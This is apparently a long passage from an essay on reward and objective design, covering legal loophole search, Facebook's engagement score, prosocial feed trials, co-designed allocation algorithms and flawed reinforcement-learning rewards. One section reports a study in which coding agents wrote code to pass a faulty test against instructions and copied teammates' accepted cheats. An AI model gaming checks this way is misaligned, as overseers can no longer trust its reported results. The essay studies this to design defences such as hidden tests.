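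The simulated institution also enforces its rules quite literally, which real ones need not do. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) discusses researchers who used language models to find many apparently unrecorded flaws in German law. They note that courts neutralize most such exploits through interpretation. A judge can disallow a scheme for defeating a law's purpose, even if the wording permits it. Some of SocioHack's loopholes might therefore earn nothing in practice.

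Lawyers distinguish between precise rules, such as a speed limit, and broad standards, such as a duty to drive carefully, which leave more to the judge. *can we rely on law* describes general anti-avoidance rules, which let courts recalculate the tax due on a transaction arranged mainly to avoid it. But under a standard, honest participants can't be sure in advance what the law allows. Standards also work best when unusual cases are rare, because a court has to consider each one on its merits. If AI makes legal schemes cheap, courts may face thousands of plausible ones at once, while the people behind them carry on. Clark expects something like an "institutional DDoS", named after the attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests.

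The essay is still optimistic, provided that governments prepare. They decide what counts as winning a case, can require licences and disclosure, and may be able to use the strongest models before anyone else. But companies adopt new tools faster, can study published rules in private, and may need to find only one loophole.

The team tested only open-weight models, all well behind the best available. It didn't test formal checks of the rules, monitoring after deployment, or human red teams, who deliberately look for weaknesses. The poor results for penalties and self-review are weak evidence of how well these untested measures would work.

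### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Rule writers can use the same search. A ministry could turn a draft law into a training environment, train a model to profit from it, and fix the loopholes the model finds before the law takes effect. SocioHack's model found over half of the historical loopholes in at most 60 attempts per rule, whereas many of the real amendments came only after people had exploited the loopholes. The researchers recommend that experts check every finding, since a loophole proposed by a model is a hypothesis and not legal advice.

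Proposed loopholes in a new law need more checking than the 90.85% precision might suggest, because that figure comes from comparing strategies with existing amendments. A new law has no amendments to compare against, so an expert has to work out whether each loophole would survive in court and whether closing it would hurt people the law is meant to help. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a draft is sound. SocioHack missed 39% of the known historical loopholes, and numerical searches of learned auctions also missed many of the most profitable lies.

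One way to estimate how much a search misses is to plant flaws in advance. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), lawyers spent 3 to 10 hours per puzzle making small changes to real legislation that looked harmless but created serious gaps. In one case, they altered a few definitions so that the law did not cover conduct most people would expect to be illegal. A ministry could run its tool on altered drafts like these and count how many planted flaws it found before relying on it for a real draft.

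There are already signs that this kind of checking is useful. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a language model found an apparently new way to reduce US taxes, and suggests that tax agencies could use such models to find abuse. In Estonia, a member of the public used an AI error checker on gambling-tax legislation and found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the government about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

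A repaired draft should go through the same process, because the long SocioHack runs suggest that the first patch will often change only the wording. Testers should measure what happens to the people the law is meant to protect, as well as the participant's score.

### When one agent's cheat becomes everyone's

SocioHack's models each looked for loopholes on their own. In practice, a loophole that one participant finds may soon be available to many others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents built by OpenAI shared exploits on a message board and bad behaviour seemed to spread among them. It is unclear how much the board contributed, since the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

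Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoids this problem by controlling what each agent sees. The study ran 17 experiments with six leading commercial models, and most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, even if the agent had cheated by writing it just to pass the faulty one. Unlike SocioHack's strategies, this cheating broke a written rule.

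Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

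Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Agents probably copied accepted cheats for two reasons, and rejecting a cheat removes only the first. First, the accepted label acts as permission, and some agents cited it in their written reasoning. Second, the record gave agents a worked example of how to pass the faulty test, which honest code could not do, and they could still see that example after the reviewer rejected it. A regulator that publishes a detailed account of a tax scheme when banning it could create the same problem, if readers can adapt the method.

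Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But after the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. It is less certain whether the cheating lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than others to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

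The models' weights did not change, so the differences between conditions came from what the agents saw, not from a change in their objective. Training may still matter, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted.

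Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted. Hidden tests would enforce the rule that the instructions only stated, since code written to fit the visible tests would usually fail them. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, because it would remove the worked example as well as the approval, but the experiments didn't test this.

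## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score: a composite goal in a live system

Facebook tried a composite goal on real people, whereas SocioHack simulated both its institutions and the people its plans would affect. In January 2018, Facebook changed the software that ranks posts in its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Its stated aim was to improve users' well-being. The planner here is the ranking software. The participants are the feed's users, who numbered nearly three billion by 2021, and the publishers, politicians and others who want to reach them.

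### Research on talking and scrolling

Facebook based the change on research that distinguished passive reading from active conversation. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a review by two of the company's researchers, describes an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. A study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially when they talked with close friends, but that broadcasting status updates alone wasn't enough.

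Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's news feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. People would see less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

Internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company feared users might eventually leave altogether.

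### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook built the first version of the score in just over a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the weights from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" and a reshare without added text were each worth 5. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15, although Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment of about five different words could qualify. The company could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

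In simplified form, the ranking worked out

score = Σ (points for an interaction × predicted chance of that interaction)

for each post and each user. The real system also used thousands of other signals.

Suppose one friend posts a photo of a new puppy, and another shares an article attacking a political party. The software predicts that 100 users would give the puppy 40 likes, 6 "love" reactions and 1 significant comment. They would give the article 10 likes, 12 "angry" reactions and 2 significant comments. The table shows the total points under the weights that Facebook used for reactions over the years, assuming that a comment was always worth 30:

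| Points for reactions | Puppy | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Every interaction counts once, for comparison | **47** | 24 |
| Early 2018: all reactions 5 | 100 | **130** |
| Later in 2018: all reactions 4 | 94 | **118** |
| 2020: all reactions 1.5 | 79 | **88** |
| Autumn 2020: "love" 2, "angry" 0 | **82** | 70 |

The puppy gets almost twice as many interactions, but the article ranks higher until angry reactions stop counting. Even then, a third comment would put the article back ahead, 100 points to 82. A comment earns the same 30 points whether it is a congratulation or an insult. The multiplier for strangers would cut the article's early-2018 score from 130 to 39 if all its interactions came from strangers, but it doesn't lower the score when friends quarrel.

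To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared. The company also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which matters to Facebook's business but is not a measure of well-being. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

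### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people are "guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting its articles on animals and self-care noticed. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

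BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year, but Facebook's own analysis that November supported part of the complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. A researcher who looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

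These accounts are good evidence that some parties deliberately adapted, since the parties were describing their own conduct. They are weaker evidence of how much politics changed overall, because the Polish figure is one team's estimate and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues. But that rise covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so it began before the new ranking, and the clashes are another obvious cause.

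People also gamed the score in much cruder ways. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a comment of just "yes" or a full stop was worth 15 likes until autumn 2020, and that people often used such comments to push posts up the feed. Mosseri had promised in 2018 to demote posts that goaded people into commenting, but the scoring formula still rewarded the comments themselves.

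Data on what Americans clicked only partly match what critics of the score would expect. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. Around the 2018 change, as critics would expect, engagement with news started rising, the gap between the sites that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened, and the quality of the news they read fell. But in early 2020 Facebook apparently reduced the weight of reshares to limit divisive posts, and the gap widened again, more sharply, while engagement fell.

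Fraxanet and colleagues suggest a reason. People at the political extremes write a disproportionate share of comments, but this is much less true of reshares. Reducing the weight of reshares could therefore have made comments, and the people who write most of them, relatively more important. The explanation is plausible, but the second change coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the data cannot separate their effects.

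### What happened to the angry reaction

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, reasoning that they showed stronger feeling and kept people engaged. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

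The meaning of the reaction was also unclear. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would make the feed show more posts like it.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Merrill and Oremus make it seem that Facebook singled out anger, when all five new reactions had the same weight. Figures in a 2020 document support the objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. Anger was a small part of the total, but it could still decide how the posts that attracted it were ranked.

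In July 2019, staff proposed lowering the weight of some reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide change at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others. In 2020, further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook then cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that autumn it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

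After the cut to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is the most direct evidence in the documents that one part of the score was doing harm. But Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, including one-character comments, so the cut may not explain all of these changes.

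### Fixes judged by the score they would lower

Other safeguards reduced a harmful post's score. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top. Leaving harmful posts out of the feed would have worked whatever their score, as hard constraints did in the learned auctions.

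Staff also wanted to change how the formula treated chains of reshares. The formula gave a post extra credit if people further along the chain were likely to comment on it or share it again. In tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if it materially lowered the interactions score.

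That condition made the formula hard to correct. If the score counts quarrels as meaningful interactions, a change that prevents quarrels will lower the score and look like a loss. To judge the change, designers need some other measure, such as whether users are glad to have seen a post. Facebook had some evidence of this kind from its surveys in the summer of 2018. Many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined, although they found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

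Facebook disputes reporters' accounts of these decisions. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), its vice president for global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and inventing motives. He argued that a company can reject a researcher's idea because of its other drawbacks without ignoring the research. A spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the US had been growing long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team works to limit this.

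These replies are partly reasonable. The documents don't show that the score caused political division in general, and journalists saw only part of the company's records. But Clegg does not discuss the score in his reply, and Backstrom concedes that people gamed it.

### Exploitation in both directions

Strong evidence shows that producers gamed the score. Political parties said they posted more attacks because attacks spread further, and people wrote empty comments to collect points.

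The ranking also appears to have exploited users' reactions. The trust-game experiments showed that a learned policy can steer people's choices, and Facebook's software could raise its score by showing people posts that provoked them. Harm to those readers is harder to establish, because the 2018 surveys covered the whole feed and the later research on angry reactions covered how people felt about reactions to their own posts. Disturbing content fell after the 2020 change, which suggests that readers had been worse off before it, but the reports do not measure their well-being before and after.

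The two kinds of exploitation probably reinforced each other. If the ranking promotes provocative posts, their authors learn to write more of them, so the ranking has more of them to promote. Simulations with a fixed supply of posts would not reproduce this.

The score also served Facebook's own interests, which makes the case a poor test of welfare rewards in general. When the new ranking reduced daily use among Android users in India, the company brought back more recommended video, although it had changed the ranking partly to reduce passive video watching. By September 2018, it was using a mixture of the two approaches in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that the score no longer worked as a way to increase visits. To encourage people to use live video, Facebook also gave it up to 600 times the normal weight, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely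 fast.

A company interested only in users' well-being might have chosen different weights and corrected them sooner. It would still have had to infer well-being from clicks and comments or find a better measure. Facebook never ran the whole platform on such a measure, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from its commercial goals and how much from the difficulty of measuring well-being.

In 2021, Facebook began putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how later changes affected news. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists many of the predictions behind the current feed but not their weights, so outsiders can't check what the feed rewards most.

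### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Facebook's parent company tried several changes to engagement-based feeds that might be expected to make users less hostile. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. None had a measurable effect on polarization.

The last of these experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, covered 23,377 users and cut their exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Users given the chronological feed engaged less, were less satisfied and saw more political content from untrustworthy sources.

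These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of a different feed will change people's politics, but weaker evidence about the effects of the 2018 score. Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison may have been less harmful than usual. The experiments also changed what some people saw without changing what publishers had learned to post.

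A feed's effects can also last after someone switches it off. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Switching people from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect. One reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Neither switch changed how hostile people felt towards the other party.

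### Ranking by what people say they want

A more direct test of the objective is to ask people whether they want the posts the ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

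Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed and 0.24 more hostile towards political opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings normally vary, so these are small to moderate differences. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06) but liked the political ones less (−0.18). These results are better evidence than Facebook's documents that a ranking can gain engagement from reactions users would rather not have. However, they come from a different platform and from people's judgments of about twenty tweets at a single time.

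Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the tweets they said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was about as hostile towards those opponents as the ranked feed, so users' stated wishes gave little protection to people outside their own group. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more tweets from their own side.

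### Five prosocial feeds

Researchers have since added such criteria to real feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), they moved hostile political posts lower on X. After ten days, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing party had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest test. The researchers recruited 9,386 people to use a browser extension that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. Participants were randomly assigned the normal feed or one of five alternatives, including three that expert judges had picked in a competition.

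One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. Of the other three, one added reliable news, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one showed people posts that challenged political stereotypes.

Together, the alternatives reduced the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points, or roughly two and a half years of its long-term rise in the US. Only two of the five had statistically significant effects on the study's index of polarization. One added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. Promoting constructive posts alone did not have a significant effect, although the difference between that version and the one that also demoted hostile posts could be due to chance.

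The effects on use were small and varied by platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce the attention a platform gets, and Facebook's data after it stopped counting angry reactions are consistent with this. The trial found less polarization but no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline was clearest among those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. A designer who wants to reduce polarization and improve users' welfare has to measure them separately.

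The trial probably understates what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones. It also could not test how publishers would respond, because it changed the feeds of only a tiny part of their audience. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would post more constructive material if a whole platform rewarded it. The Polish and Spanish parties' response to Facebook's score makes that plausible, but it also suggests that some publishers would learn to meet the new criteria without changing their purpose, for example by presenting an attack on opponents as a compassionate personal story. A platform could test this by introducing the new ranking for everyone in a few randomly chosen countries and tracking what publishers post and how readers respond.

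## Designing the objective with experts and affected people

Facebook surveyed its users, but its own staff chose the weights. Co-design goes further by letting domain experts, affected people or both help choose the objective. They may know things the programmers don't. In Boston, for example, developers tried to reduce racial disparities with software that set school starting times. The software ignored constraints that mattered to the people affected, so the city never adopted it.

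That example comes from *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). The researchers spent a year helping a food charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff design a way to share out donations.

### Food donations allocated by vote

The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff called dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and one dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas get less food.

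Lee and colleagues worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple) and six donors. The procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors, including travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty and how recently the recipient had received food.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which should get the donation. A statistical model estimated how much each factor mattered to that person.
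3. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the model and pick whichever represented them better.
4. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule then combines the rankings by giving an organisation one point for each organisation ranked below it.
5. The software shows a dispatcher the twelve organisations with the most points, and the dispatcher decides.

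Ten of the fifteen participants who completed every stage preferred the model trained on their choices to the rule they had written. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. The volunteers' models varied widely, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time.

The researchers then ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

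| | Dispatchers | Co-designed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The greater equality is weak evidence for co-design, because choosing at random among eligible organisations gave a lower Gini index, 0.32. Almost any rule that ignored the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more widely. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since neither the dispatchers nor random choice favoured them. But the study didn't test a formula written by the researchers alone, which might have done as well. It also left out the dispatcher, who in practice could keep picking familiar organisations from the list of twelve.

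### Who gets how many votes

All but one participant thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The members of each group shared its votes equally, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each person from a recipient organisation had 3.

Participants gave the staff the most votes because the staff know the whole operation. But the staff also have to find drivers, and their models put more weight on travel time than most others did. The people with the most expertise therefore also had an interest in the result, and the procedure did not separate their expertise from that interest.

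The choice of factors gave the organisers further influence, because a pantry can't use its votes, however many it has, to support a factor that the models leave out. The choice drew on earlier research into fair allocation at the charity, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, the last of whom worked for 412 Food Rescue. The researchers kept the factors that people mentioned most and that had reliable data. Participants had said that how quickly an organisation could hand out its food mattered, but this was not among the eight factors.

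Voters may also have a reason to misreport their views. Suppose three people rank four organisations:

| | Shelter | Pantry | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second voter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third voter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | **8** | 3 | 0 |

If the first voter dishonestly ranks the pantry last, it drops to 6 points and the shelter wins with 7. Lee and colleagues seem too optimistic when they think such tactics are virtually impossible in their system because each person's model votes on many unpredictable donations. A pantry's size and the poverty around it hardly change, so a manager who exaggerates the importance of whichever factor favours the pantry would raise its rank repeatedly. One manager with 3 votes would gain little, but several similar organisations might gain more. The researchers say this needs testing in real use.

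Other voting rules can make unequal influence easier to see. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a public budget. A committee of citizens defines the kinds of benefit that count, and these kinds are built into the algorithm. Each participant has a virtual budget and afterwards gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent it.

### Kidney priorities from public judgements

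Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. Many exchanges give some patients priority, using weights set by a committee. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried taking the weights from the public instead.

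They first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy should and should not consider, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. From these they made eight patient profiles, and 289 other people chose between every possible pair. The researchers then gave each profile a score so that

chance of choosing A over B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems came first, with a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission came second, with 0.236. A 70-year-old with skin cancer in remission who had been a heavy drinker came last, with 0.003.

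These scores come from a survey in which respondents chose only who should get a single kidney. They did not judge how many patients of one kind matter as much as one patient of another, so the scores are not welfare weights. An algorithm that maximised the total score would save one patient with the top profile rather than four with the second, because 4 × 0.236 is only 0.944. Freedman and colleagues therefore made the number of transplants a hard constraint. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible that day, then uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that achieve it.

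In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. When the scores were used, however, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs with blood types that are hard to match. The constraint protected the number of transplants, as intended, but it did not protect older patients who drank and had hard-to-match blood types.

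In the simulations, the exact scores also hardly mattered as long as their order stayed the same. This helps because people's answers are not very stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on controversial cases. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, the rate was only about 1% in the larger of the paper's two studies.

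A later study of 404 people, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found that people's answers changed 6 to 20% of the time. Models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others were just inconsistent. Some changes may be improvements. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count when they had to explain their reasoning.

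*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward against a person's stated preferences, but warns that the check may mislead if those are not the person's real preferences. Public judgements are therefore an unreliable basis for precise weights in hard cases, but a better one for limits that nearly everyone accepts, because people's answers about those limits stay the same from one day to the next.

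Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers involved first. A doctor could, for example, explain how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's chances.

### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

Specialists in reinforcement learning also find it hard to write an objective that captures what they intend. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 of them for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a very simple task.

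In this task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
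|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and keep drinking without eating, even though each number looks sensible. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps away, so an agent that leaves the water has about a 39% chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. If it gets thirsty on the way, it loses a point at every step until it drinks, whereas an agent that stays by the water earns 0.3 on most steps.

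Twenty-five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. The rewards failed mainly because participants ranked how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. The designer of a welfare reward could easily make the same mistake, for example by rewarding a planner at every step for a moderately good state that it should be trying to leave.

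Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one training method. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted reward scored about 1,000. The test is slightly harsh, since the researchers had asked participants to train one good agent rather than write a reward that would work with any algorithm.

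The team's own experiments support the finding, though. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. So if the designers of a tax planner adjust the weight on equality until the results look good, they may have found a weight that suits their algorithm, and the same weight could produce quite different taxes with another algorithm.

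This evidence all comes from a single toy task, but related work is consistent with it. McKinney and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards learned from data can also fail when researchers use them to train a new agent. Newer systems use language models to draft rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites two, REvolve, which uses human feedback, and RF-Agent, which searches through many possible rewards. Such systems can try far more rewards than a person can, but if they test every draft with the same algorithm and simulator, they could overfit in the same way.

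### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Published rewards for self-driving cars contain more alarming mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward's score for a car that crashes halfway through a trip and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

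For example, suppose a car earns 10 points for a complete trip, 5 for half a trip and nothing for staying parked. If it loses 3 points for a crash, a car that crashes halfway still scores 2, which beats parking. If it loses 20 points, the same car scores −15, which is worse than parking. But driving is still worthwhile if the car completes more than 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, because it breaks even at 60% (0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15). If trips are 10 kilometres long, that allows about one crash every 20 kilometres. Because the car earns one point per kilometre, the penalty would have to be a million points to make driving worthwhile only above a million kilometres per crash.

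Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the published rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable.

These were research systems, one of them for a racing game, and their designers had a reason to keep penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty for crashing can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, as the AI Economist's designers did when they phased in the disutility of labour. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still found too little attention to reward design and to conflicts between objectives.

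A less obvious flaw, found in 13 of the 19 papers, was rewarding habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of the results of good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. If points depend on distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

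### What experts can and cannot foresee

Understanding the taxi example takes some idea of what passengers want, but no skill in machine learning. Domain experts and affected people are most useful for this kind of knowledge. They can point out missing variables, such as how quickly a pantry can hand out food. They can also warn about known abuses. For example, a tax adviser could have told the AI Economist's designers that people shift income between years. Finally, they can identify outcomes that nobody should accept and suggest a plausible range for the weights.

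A varied group will probably notice more than people from a single profession. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a small study, six participants added missing actors and links to a map of how a public body's algorithm was governed. Their additions differed clearly by role. Staff of civil society organisations, for example, asked about technical details and how citizens could complain.

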